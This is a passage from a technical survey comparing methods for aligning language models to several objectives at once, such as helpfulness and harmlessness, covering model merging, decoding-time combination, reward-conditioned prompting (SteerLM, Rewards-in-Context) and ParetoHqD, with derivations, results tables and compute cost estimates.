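The averaged model easily satisfies linear mode connectivity, since random switching between the specialists would score only −4 and −10. However, the model trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 dominates it. Other averaging coefficients would not help, because the straight line between the specialists touches the front only at its two ends. Averaging falls short because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first. The best compromise therefore lies closer to the second specialist's value of $y$, but the averaged model's value is halfway between the two specialists' values.

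Xie and colleagues train at mixed weightings instead. In the example, they train one model with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and another with 0.6 and 0.4. The average of the two is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best model for equal weights. For $n$ objectives they train $n$ such models, which they call backbones. Each is trained with a weight of $\beta$ on one objective and the rest split equally among the others (here $\beta$ is a share of the reward, not the KL penalty). They choose $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1 by training briefly with several values and comparing the results. If $\beta$ is too low, the backbones are too similar to steer with.

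To serve a user, the developer finds coefficients that combine the backbones' weightings into the user's weighting. A user who wants 0.4 and 0.6 gets the first backbone. A user who wants 0.9 and 0.1 lies outside the range of the backbones, so the coefficients are 2.5 for one and −1.5 for the other. In the example this gives $y=-0.06$. The best value is 0.38 and plain averaging of the specialists gives 0.8, so the new method is slightly further off than the old one. Xie and colleagues report better fronts than earlier merging methods in their language-model experiments, but the example suggests that mixed weightings improve the middle of the front partly by making the ends worse. That is a good trade-off if most users want the middle. A developer who knows the wanted range could train at its two ends, for example at weights of 0.7 and 1 on the first objective. Xie and colleagues choose $\beta$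 by the quality of the front rather than by what users want.

### Making specialists easier to average

Two methods from 2026 keep one specialist per objective but change how the developer trains it. Xu and colleagues blame bad merges on the conflicting preference pairs they found in the training data, because specialists trained on such pairs change their parameters in incompatible ways. Their method, VC-Soup, removes these pairs before training. For each pair, let $g_i$ be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one on value $i$, after rescaling. The consistency score is

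$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2}}$$

A pair with leads of 1 and 1 scores 1, a pair with 2 and −1 scores 0.32, and a pair with 1 and −1 scores 0. With two values, a threshold of 0.7 removes almost every pair on which the values disagree. Xu and colleagues train a DPO specialist for each value on the remaining pairs, average the specialists with various coefficients, and discard the dominated results. They tested the effect of each step with LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic-HH:

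| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness specialist, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness specialist, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Average of these two | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness specialist, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness specialist, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| VC-Soup | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Plain averaging of the specialists does far better here than switching between them at random, and filtering helps even more. Even without merging, the filtered helpfulness specialist dominates the average of the unfiltered specialists, and VC-Soup improves on both of that specialist's scores.

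The filter also narrows the range of models a deployer can choose from. On harmlessness, the two unfiltered specialists are 3.67 points apart and the filtered ones only 0.59. Xu and colleagues observe that stricter thresholds make the front shorter. A deployer who needs a harmlessness of 1 can get it from one of the unfiltered specialists but from neither filtered one. For a deployer with no use for the extremes, the filter removes training data that mostly served a region they don't want, and training on the smaller dataset takes less compute.

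In the experiments that added honesty as a third value, reward models scored the models' answers to 200 test prompts. Plain averaging produced a model that scored −1.381 on harmlessness, worse than before alignment. VC-Soup scored 2.617 on helpfulness, 0.106 on harmlessness and 4.439 on honesty. A model trained on a weighted sum of the three DPO losses did better on harmlessness, at 0.455. In the two-value experiments, GPT-4 preferred VC-Soup's answers to those of every competing method on every value.

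*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) trains a version of the network that is exactly linear around its starting point, because averaging relies on the network being nearly linear there. The original parameters stay frozen, and DPO adjusts only $\Delta$ in the output $f(x;\theta_0)+G(x)\Delta$. Each objective gets its own $\Delta$, and the user chooses how much of each to add. The extra derivative calculation raised training time from about 2.5 to 3.5 hours per objective.

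He tested this on helpfulness and verbosity with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 6,000 preference pairs per objective. On 100 test prompts, the linear updates gave higher helpfulness at similar or lower verbosity across almost the whole front. The difference was clearest when he kept the helpfulness update at full strength and multiplied the verbosity update by up to 5. The linear version changed smoothly, while some combinations of ordinary DPO updates lost much of their helpfulness. Going beyond the specialists this way would let a developer cover more of the front with the same two runs. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model, one pair of objectives and 100 prompts.

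VC-Soup makes the updates more alike, whereas Erdogan's helpfulness and verbosity updates are almost at right angles, even more so than with ordinary DPO. Similar updates are easy to average but limit how far the developer can steer the model. Updates at right angles may interfere less when the developer adds them, and each can still change the model in its own way.

### Combining predictions during generation

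A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine these probabilities across specialists, a method they call multi-objective decoding (MOD). It follows from the exact solution of the RLHF problem. Suppose that every specialist is that solution for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, so that $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_i(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by $Z_i(x)$. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference model appears exactly once in the product:

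$$\prod_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\big)}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities add up to one gives the ideal model for the weighted reward, which is also the target of a MORLHF run with those weights. The developer needs neither another training run nor the reward models. This result requires all the specialists to have the same $\beta$. If they used different penalties $\beta_i$, the product would be ideal for $\sum_i (w_i/\beta_i)\,r_i$, and the objectives would no longer count equally when each weight is one half.

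Multiplying probabilities has a different effect from switching between models at random. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal, a careful answer and a blunt one. The helpfulness specialist gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59, and the harmlessness specialist gives them 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. Choosing a specialist by coin flip produces the careful answer 40 per cent of the time. The equally weighted product produces it 72 per cent of the time, because each of the other answers is very improbable under one of the specialists.

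The derivation applies to whole responses, and nobody can list every possible response in order to rescale the product. Shi and colleagues therefore apply it to one token at a time and choose the token with the largest

$$\prod_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i(\text{token}\mid x,\text{text so far})^{w_i}$$

The token-by-token rule is only an approximation, because it ignores what is likely to follow each token. Suppose both specialists start an answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and with "Perhaps" 40 per cent of the time. After "Yes", one continues with full instructions 99 per cent of the time, and the other continues with a warning 99 per cent of the time. After "Perhaps", both give the same careful answer. With equal weights, the token-by-token rule picks "Yes" as the more likely first token. The exact product for whole answers gives the careful answer a probability of 77 per cent, because the two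 specialists assign very different probabilities to what follows "Yes". Real specialists add a further error, since none of them solves its own RLHF problem exactly.

The approximation performed well in tests. Shi and colleagues trained specialists from LLaMA2-7B with PPO and compared eleven weightings on Reddit summaries. MOD's front was generally above those of rewarded soups and MORLHF. On the assistant task, MOD clearly beat rewarded soups for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but it trailed MORLHF on harmlessness and humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of parameter averaging. It did slightly worse than MODPO in a test on safety data.

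MOD's lead over averaging makes sense, because multiplying probabilities amounts to adding the scores that each network computes before turning them into probabilities, and averaging parameters approximates this sum only for small updates. Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging cannot always produce the ideal model. MOD is more flexible too, since its models need only share a vocabulary of tokens, whereas averaging needs the same architecture and starting point. Shi and colleagues combined models with 13 billion parameters and one with seven billion, although the derivation does not strictly cover models with different starting points.

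The drawback is that every token requires a forward pass, one complete calculation through the network, for each specialist. The specialists must also be in memory together. LoRA adapters on a shared model take up much less memory, but each still requires its own pass.

### Steering without training specialists

Some methods leave the main model as it is and steer it during generation. With *GenARM* (2024), the developer trains a separate reward model for each objective. An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, but these are language models themselves, and the reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

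$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The reward models can score every possible next token and shift the main model's choice towards tokens with a high weighted reward. Each step takes one pass through the main model and one through each reward model. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate reward models with a single one. According to *UniARM* (2026), the weight vector determines how parts of this model's parameters are combined, so each token needs only two passes, however many objectives there are.

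MATO, a method by Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, needs no training at all. The user describes each preference in words, such as "use concise language". The method compares the probability of each token with and without that description in the prompt, and uses the difference as a reward. During the answer, it raises the weight of any preference that the text so far has neglected:

$$w_i^{*}\;\propto\; w_i\,\exp\!\big(-\hat R_i/\tau\big)$$

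Here $\hat R_i$ is the reward collected so far for preference $i$, and a higher $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to the user's own. The method then refines the probabilities in up to 80 small numerical steps for each token. It needs one pass with each description, one with all of them together and one with none, so two preferences take four passes.

MATO with Qwen3-8B averaged 4.30 out of 5, as scored by GPT-4o, on answers that had to satisfy four preferences at once. Listing the preferences in the prompt averaged 4.19. The gain is small for so much extra computation, but listing preferences gives poor control over their relative weights. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, MATO spread its answers along the front much better than the other training-free methods.

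Fu, Hou and colleagues (*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, 2025) use two prompts per objective, one that encourages the behaviour and one that discourages it. To write the prompts, they repeatedly sample answers, score them with a reward model, and have a commercial language model turn the best and worst answers into instructions. During generation, their method, MCA, favours tokens that are more probable under the encouraging prompt than under the discouraging one, which takes two passes per objective. MCA trains no language model but needs a reward model for each objective.

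MCA's prompts improved an untrained model much less than training did. The tests used Anthropic-HH, steered towards helpfulness and harmlessness one at a time, and averaged the two scores. The prompts raised untrained LLaMA-2-7B from 0.15 to 0.50, while models that PPO had trained for each value scored 2.73 without the prompts and 2.83 with them. A developer who needs the far ends of the front will probably still have to train models.

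In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train one model to rewrite other models' answers. Its input is a question, a first answer and a list of objectives to improve. Since it only needs the text of the answer, it also works with commercial models whose parameters are secret, and the developer doesn't have to retrain it when the main model changes. They report using up to 93.63 per cent fewer GPU training hours than earlier methods. A version with 1.1 billion parameters raised the win rates of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model on Anthropic-HH by an average of 12.19 per cent. But users have to wait for a complete first answer and then for the rewritten one. They also can't give the objectives weights, so they have no direct way to ask for 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness.

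### When slower generation costs more than training

A developer pays for training once, but for slower generation with every answer. If a method saves $H$ hours of training and adds $s$ seconds per token, the saving is gone after

$$\frac{3600\,H}{s}$$

tokens, assuming that an hour costs the same in training and in use. Luo and colleagues measured both for several methods:

| Method | Training hours | Seconds per token |
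|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 143.77 | 0.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| MOD | 131.43 | 0.12 |
| MATO | 0 | 0.16 |

MATO saves 143.77 hours of training compared with MORLHF but adds 0.11 seconds per token, so the total times are equal after about 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 15,700 answers of 300 tokens each. Rewards-in-Context takes only 3.4 hours to train, so MATO takes more total time than it does after about 370 answers.

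MOD's saving depends on how many MORLHF runs it replaces, and much of the apparent saving comes from comparing it with runs that nobody needed. The estimates here use the 9.3 hours per run from Lee and colleagues and the extra 0.07 seconds per token from the table. With two objectives, two specialists replace eleven runs, which saves about 83 hours. Slower decoding cancels that saving after 4.3 million tokens, or about 14,300 answers, which a service with 10,000 answers a day would reach in a day and a half. If users only want the four runs with a first weight of at least 0.7, MOD saves just two runs and breaks even after about 3,200 answers. The gap is much wider with five objectives. If each further specialist adds another 0.07 seconds per token, MOD breaks even with the full grid after about 400,000 answers, but with the 35 wanted runs after only about 12,000.

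These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different machines and treat waiting time as compute. A server that handles many requests at once uses its hardware more efficiently. Luo and colleagues cut MATO's time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token by running its passes in parallel, but each pass still uses compute. Even if the true break-even points were ten times higher, a busy service would reach many of them within weeks. Combining predictions is therefore most useful for trying out weightings and for trade-offs that few people request. Rewarded soups has no such break-even point, because an averaged model runs at normal speed. The remaining question is how close it comes to a model trained for the purpose.

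### Merged models compared with direct training

Tsoi and Dönmez measured this for MODPO using Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a fine set of models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a coarse set with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. They then compared two ways to serve target weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first uses the trained model with the nearest weight, or the lower weight in a tie. The second averages the LoRA adapters of the target's two neighbours in the fine set. Neither method requires more training. For comparison, they also trained a model directly at each target.

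Two existing models scored the answers to 700 test prompts, one for helpfulness (higher is better) and the other for harm (lower is better). The gap is the absolute difference from the directly trained model's score. The averages leave out the target of 0.5 because the coarse set already contains the model for that target.

| | Nearest in fine set | Nearest in coarse set | Merged neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
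| Mean gap in reward | 1.06 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| Mean gap in cost | 2.32 | 2.79 | 1.18 |

As the helpfulness weight goes from 0 to 1, the reward rises by 10.7 points and the cost by 15.6, so the merged models' gaps are about 10 per cent of the reward range and 8 per cent of the cost range. Merging had the smallest combined gap, but it was not the closest at every target. Five of ten comparisons between merged and directly trained models showed no detectable difference, compared with two of ten for the nearest model in the fine set. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that both methods are useful but neither reliably matches direct training. They recommend training directly when the exact behaviour at a weight matters.

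Reuse looks better when the direction of each gap is considered, since the size alone doesn't show which model is better. The table gives each reused model's reward and cost, in that order, minus those of the directly trained model. A plus for reward and a minus for cost are both improvements.

| Target weight | Lower neighbour | Merged | Upper neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.02, −4.90 | −0.67, −2.82 | +1.21, −0.43 |
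| 0.3 | −0.25, −3.44 | +0.17, −1.17 | +1.18, +0.28 |
| 0.5 | −1.04, −2.12 | +0.05, +0.15 | +1.01, +1.92 |
| 0.7 | +0.93, −0.73 | +1.55, +0.27 | +2.26, +1.18 |
| 0.9 | +1.05, −0.22 | +2.06, +0.45 | +3.73, +1.23 |

At 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, a neighbouring model dominates the directly trained one, with a higher reward and a lower cost. At 0.3, the merged model dominates the directly trained one. The directly trained models dominate none of the merged ones. At 0.9, for example, the merged model is more helpful, with a reward 2.06 higher, but its cost is also slightly higher. Training the five extra models would have given a developer only one that clearly filled a hole in the front, at 0.5, and the merged model there was almost identical.

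The experiment is too small to show that merging is as good as training. Tsoi and Dönmez again trained each model with only one random seed. A neighbour dominates three of the five direct models, which suggests that the scores would change a good deal in a repeat. All the targets lie exactly halfway between two trained weights, so merging at other positions remains untested. Two models in the fine set are therefore always equally near the target, and choosing the upper one instead would have changed the fine set's mean gaps from 1.06 and 2.32 to about 2.10 and 0.78. The neighbours are also only 0.2 apart in weight, which makes them easier to merge than the specialists in rewarded soups, which sit at opposite ends of the range.

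## Writing the desired rewards into the prompt

A developer can also train a single model that takes the desired scores as an input. Each response in the training data is labeled with its scores from the reward models, and the model learns which kind of response goes with which scores. To get a particular balance later, the deployer writes the matching scores into the prompt. The model needs only supervised fine-tuning, and it generates responses at normal speed. However, someone has to decide which scores to ask for, and the training data may not include a response that earned them.

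### SteerLM, the forerunner

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model this way with seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, each rated from 0 to 9. They first trained a language model to predict the ratings that people had given to 48,800 conversations. They used this predictor to rate their training data, which also included 348,600 conversations from Anthropic-HH. Next they fine-tuned the main model to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the ratings. Finally, they generated new responses with quality set to 9, rated these too, and fine-tuned again using the new ratings instead of the requested 9.

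Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy every response it sees, so bad responses in the training data make the model worse. SteerLM puts each response's ratings in the prompt, so the model learns to write bad responses only when the prompt contains low ratings. Adding human ratings to the prompts raised the model's score, as judged by GPT-4, from 79.7 to 96.2 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's.

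The steering worked in the intended direction, but not very evenly. On 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, an automatic classifier gave the replies an average toxicity of 0.063 with the toxicity setting at 0, and 0.104 with it at 9. When asked for a joke, the model told one with the humour setting at 9, but at 6 or lower it said it didn't know any.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that nothing in this training forces the responses to earn the requested ratings. Their SteerLM 2.0 adds a correction. For a requested set of ratings $a$, the ideal model is

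$$\pi^{*}(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\; P(a\mid x,y)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the probability, according to the reward model, that response $y$ has those ratings. They sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the model towards this target. In theory the training should cover many sets of ratings. They only wanted good answers, however, so they trained for a single set: the top rating of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. All the extra compute therefore went to a point that somebody wanted. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test with multi-part instructions, rose slightly, from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. They did not test whether it had become better at following other requests.

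Researchers still compare new methods with SteerLM-style prompts, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026), but SteerLM was not designed to find the best trade-offs between attributes.

### How RiC trains its model

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), adapted the idea to the Pareto front. (This Yang is not the one who developed MetaAligner.) RiC has two training stages.

The first stage uses a fixed dataset. Yang and colleagues ran every reward model on every response and rescaled each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They rounded the results to one decimal place and added them to the prompt, with a marker for each objective. A response that is safer than average but slightly less helpful might come with a harmlessness of 1.3 and a helpfulness of −0.4. The model then learns to reproduce the response from the extended prompt, by minimising

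$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x,\, r_1,\dots,r_M,\, y_{<t}\big)\right]$$

which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$ as extra input. For their assistant task they trained LLaMA2-7B on 160,000 prompts and responses from Anthropic-HH. They took 20,000 steps with eight examples each, which amounts to one pass through the data.

Most responses in the dataset have middling scores, and very few lie near the front. The second stage produces more responses near the front. The developer draws 20,000 prompts from the training set and gives each one a set of target scores, with every objective at its maximum except one, which gets a random value. The model generates a response to each prompt, and the reward models score it. A filter then discards responses that score below a threshold on every objective. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 70th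 percentile of each reward. The developer labels the remaining responses with their actual scores, mixes them with some of the original data, and fine-tunes the model for another 4,000 steps. The developer can repeat this stage.

The filter is fairly lenient. With two independent scores, about half the responses would survive, since 49 per cent would fall below both thresholds. With five, 83 per cent would survive. The filter removes responses that are mediocre on every score but keeps lopsided ones, such as a response in the top 30 per cent for harmlessness that is completely useless.

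In the tests, the first stage alone gave a good front, and the second stage improved it. Most of that improvement came from training on the new responses, and the filter added little. For some pairs of objectives, Yang and colleagues skipped the second stage because the first was good enough.

### Turning weights into target scores

Users state their priorities as weights, but the model expects scores. RiC therefore needs a rule that turns one into the other. Let $z_i$ be the target for objective $i$ as a share of its range, with 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. Yang and colleagues derive the targets from a small optimisation problem. In its simplest form, it is to

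$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le 1,\quad z_i\ge 0$$

The constraint stands in for the real front, which nobody knows at this point. With two objectives and $p=2$, it is a quarter circle: a target of 1 on one objective leaves 0 for the other, and equal targets can be at most 0.71 each. The solution, and the target score $R_i$ that goes into the prompt, are

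$$z_i=\frac{w_i^{\,1/(p-1)}}{\Big(\sum_j w_j^{\,p/(p-1)}\Big)^{1/p}}, \qquad R_i = r_i^{\min}+z_i\,\big(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}\big)$$

As $p$ grows, the quarter circle bulges out into a square. In the limit every objective can reach its maximum at the same time, so all users would get the same targets. To let the weights matter again, Yang and colleagues put a simpler rule in place of the exact solution:

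$$z_i=\min\{1,\; M w_i\}$$

An objective whose weight is at least average gets the maximum target, and the others get proportionally lower targets. The main experiments used this rule.

For example, a user might give harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, with both scores running from −4 to 4. For harmlessness, $Mw_i$ is 1.6, which the rule caps at 1, so the target is 4. For helpfulness, $Mw_i$ is 0.4, so the target is $-4+0.4\times 8=-0.8$. The table compares these targets with those from $p=2$ and from a purely linear rule, $z_i=w_i$. Each cell gives the harmlessness target and then the helpfulness target.

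| Weights | Linear rule | $p=2$ | Rule used in RiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.4, −2.4 | 3.8, −2.1 | 4.0, −0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4.0, 4.0 |

With equal weights, the linear rule sets the target scores to the dataset averages, which is hardly what a user with balanced preferences wants. This rule did worst in the experiments. The other two rules produced very similar fronts, although their targets for equal weights differ by more than two standard deviations. Evidently, the model matches its targets only loosely, and raising them beyond a certain point changes little.

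### What RiC saves

Yang and colleagues measured the GPU hours for the assistant task with two objectives.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, five weightings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups, two specialists | 622.7 |
| RiC, first stage only | 54.0 |
| RiC, second stage run once | 103.6 |
| RiC, second stage run twice | 153.2 |

The full version of RiC took about 10 per cent of the GPU hours for MORLHF. That percentage depends on the number of weightings in the comparison. At 295 hours per MORLHF run, it would be 5 per cent for the usual eleven weightings and 13 per cent if users only wanted four of them. Even a developer who needed a single weighting would save about half the GPU hours. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on counting MORLHF runs that nobody needed. Adding another objective also takes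 little extra compute, since it only requires another reward model and a slightly longer prompt.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on 2,000 prompts, RiC produced a better front than MORLHF and rewarded soups, both for harmlessness versus helpfulness and for humour versus helpfulness. It also beat MODPO in a further comparison. RiC worked with models of one, three and seven billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better. However, the same reward models supplied the training scores and graded the results, and no human judges took part.

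Part of RiC's lead on Reddit summaries may come from its starting model. The original LLaMA2-7B wrote faithful summaries that the preference models scored fairly low. Supervised fine-tuning raised those scores but made the summaries less faithful. MORLHF and rewarded soups both started from the fine-tuned model, while RiC started from the original. MORLHF might also have done better if it had started from the original.

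### Training on scores that nobody requests

RiC's training data span the whole range of rewards, but under the rule in the main experiments, every request has at least one target at the maximum of about 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about five of the 160,000 responses reach 4 on a given objective, so almost every prompt in the first stage contains a combination of scores that no user will request.

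Some of this is useful, because the model has to see poor responses with low scores to learn what the scores mean. But it may need far fewer of them. When Dong and colleagues trained on only the 3,400 highest-quality responses instead of their full set of human-rated conversations, the score rose from 96.2 to 98.1 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's. Most of the data made no useful difference for a developer who only wants good answers. However, trimming the first stage of RiC would save little compute, because it takes just 54 GPU hours.

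The second stage partly corrects the mismatch. Its prompts contain the same kind of targets as real requests, and it adds responses that score well on at least one objective. But it takes about 50 GPU hours each time, almost as much as the first stage, and it covers the whole front evenly. With two objectives, its uniformly random targets are spread equally over weightings from 0 to 1. For a user who wants a harmlessness weight of at least 0.7, the useful prompts have harmlessness at 4 and helpfulness between −4 and 0.8, and they make up 30 per cent of the total. A developer who knew the wanted range could draw targets only from there, and either save about 35 GPU hours each time or produce three times as many useful examples. Yang and colleagues did not try this.

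The unwanted trade-offs also stay available in the finished model. A company that uses MORLHF can leave out the model with no weight on harmlessness, but with RiC a user can get that behaviour by changing the prompt. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted help getting a bank job under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the documents to forge. With equal weights it described an ordinary job application, and with all the weight on harmlessness it replied only that it didn't understand. They warn that malicious users could put harmful targets into the prompt, and recommend additional checks and filters. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some of the attributes unless they have an acceptable reason to change the rest.

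### Targets that are wrong or out of reach

To write a target score, the developer must know the range of each reward. That range is not well defined, because a single unusual response can stretch it. If one response in the dataset had a helpfulness of 10, the target for a weight of 0.2 would rise from −0.8 to 1.6, even though the user and the model were the same. Yang and colleagues avoid this by drawing 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and using the highest and lowest, usually around 4 and −4, in place of the real extremes. These limits are stable, but they are unrelated to what the model can achieve.

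The meaning of a score also depends on the dataset. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset for SteerLM, the default was to request the top rating on verbosity and complexity. Responses in HelpSteer2 are about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues got better answers with that dataset by requesting a 2 for both.

A more serious problem is that some targets are impossible to meet. With equal weights, RiC's prompt specifies a response four standard deviations above average on both harmlessness and helpfulness. A dataset of 160,000 responses would almost certainly contain no such response even if the two were independent, and the conflict between them makes one even less likely, so the model has to extrapolate. Yang and colleagues found with a single reward that higher targets lead to higher scores, but the rule for setting targets is also based on each target being fully achievable,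 and it takes the trade-off between objectives from the chosen value of $p$ rather than from the data.

Positively correlated objectives also cause trouble. Yang and colleagues trained RiC with two reward models whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and separately with two measures of a summary's style whose correlation was 0.35. Neither pair gave a clear front. They suspect that the model learned the correlation and then ignored one of the rewards. The targets probably contributed. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.60, responses that score 4 on the first reward average 2.4 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A user who puts all the weight on the first reward gets a prompt with a target of −4 for the second, which is eight standard deviations below that average.

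A user who gives helpfulness no weight doesn't care how helpful the answer is, but RiC turns that weight into a request for the least helpful answer possible. MORLHF training with the same weights would not push the answers to be less helpful, except where that made them safer. The model's evasive reply about the fake identity may partly result from this difference.

Gu and colleagues also criticise the rule because a target stays at its maximum once its weight exceeds $1/M$, so raising the weight further has no effect on that target. This matters little with two objectives, because the other target still moves. With three, the weights (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) both produce targets of 4, 4 and 0.8, so two users who disagree about what matters most get the same prompt. One third of all possible weight vectors for three objectives have this problem, because two of their weights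 exceed $1/3$. Setting $p=2$ would avoid it. Some later methods write the weights themselves into the prompt, so they don't need target scores.

When Gu and colleagues ran RiC, it had the second-best front on the assistant task, after their own method. On Reddit summaries, the models for different weightings were poorly spread and missed many trade-offs. They also found that 42 per cent of RiC's responses had collapsed into repetition or a few words, more than twice the share before fine-tuning. In one example, a user announced a plan to extort money from a named executive, and RiC's answer was a request to hear more about the plan, repeated over and over.

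The developers of a competing method made these measurements, but there is other evidence that conditioned models can drift into unnatural text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a SteerLM-style model moved far from the fine-tuned reference model and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its text low probability. A DPO model stayed much closer to the reference. The original SteerLM may have performed differently, since this implementation changed it. Some of the repetition may also be easy to fix, since blocking it during generation improved Tsoi and Dönmez's models.

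### ParetoHqD: choosing the data by direction

Gu and colleagues blame RiC's problems partly on the many middling responses in its training data. Their method, ParetoHqD, discards nearly all of the data. It fine-tunes a separate model for each weighting on a small set of responses that suit that weighting, and it writes no scores into the prompt.

The developer first scores all responses and keeps those that no other response dominates, which form a front of individual responses rather than of models. If this front contains too few responses, the developer adds the front of the remaining ones, and repeats this until there are enough. For eleven weightings, Gu and colleagues needed at least 550 responses.

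Next, the developer picks the responses that match each weight vector. The method draws a straight line through score space from the ideal point, where every reward has its maximum, towards the point

$$W_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,\big(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}\big)$$

and selects the 100 responses closest to that line. With the range from −4 to 4 and weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, $W$ is (2.4, −2.4). The line from (4, 4) to $W$ gives up four points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness. Suppose one response scores (3.0, 0.5) and another (2.2, 3.7). Both have a weighted sum of 2.5, so a method that ranks by weighted sums can't tell them apart. The first is only 0.12 from the line and the second is 1.67 away, so ParetoHqD prefers the first, which has the stronger emphasis on harmlessness.

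With all the weight on harmlessness, the line runs straight down from (4, 4) to (4, −4), so any response with a harmlessness near 4 is close to it, regardless of its helpfulness. The restriction to the front removes the responses that are needlessly unhelpful. This avoids asking for the worst possible helpfulness, as RiC does. The developer still has to know the range of each reward, but every target is achievable because it is a real response.

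A model can easily overfit to 100 examples, so there is a second stage of training. With two objectives, the developer takes the three models trained for weights closest to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) and has each answer 10,000 prompts. The developer then trains every model further on the 50 answers that best fit its line, taken from the most relevant of those three models. For example, a model for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 uses answers from the (1, 0) model.

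Gu and colleagues compared the methods on the assistant task with harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Collapsed responses | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 31% | 923.68 | 0.361 |
| MOD | 50% | 923.68 | 0.355 |
| MODPO | 14% | 514.19 | 0.507 |
| RiC | 42% | 132.47 | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 7% | 55.87 | 0.753 |

With only five weightings, MODPO is at some disadvantage on hypervolume. ParetoHqD also had the best front on Reddit summaries and did well with three objectives. As with RiC, the reward models used in training were also used to score the results.

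Gu and colleagues attribute the collapsed text to weighted sums, which can mix responses of very different character in the training data for one weighting. Their results suggest a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on the full dataset led to 36 per cent collapsed responses. Fine-tuning on the 100 responses with the highest weighted sum, without using lines, cut this to 6.7 per cent, and choosing by direction gave 6.1 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from using a few good examples. The lines add a better spread of models along the front, including the dents that weighted sums miss. RiC might therefore also collapse less often if its data were chosen more carefully, even with its present rule for the targets.

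The drawback of ParetoHqD is that it again needs one fine-tuned model per weighting. Training each model takes only about 0.84 GPU hours across both stages, but the deployer has to store and manage them all, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation. The deployer also has to train another model before serving a new weighting, whereas RiC can serve one immediately by changing two numbers in the prompt.

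Separate models have an advantage for a developer who knows what users want, because the developer can leave out the unwanted ones. Dropping seven of the eleven weightings saves only about 6 of the 56 GPU hours if all three sets of second-stage answers are still generated, since generating them takes 83.5 per cent of the total. But the four models with a harmlessness weight of at least 0.7 all use the same set. If the three sets take the same time to generate, a developer who trains only those four models would need about 19 GPU hours, a third of the full amount.

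## Training one steerable model online

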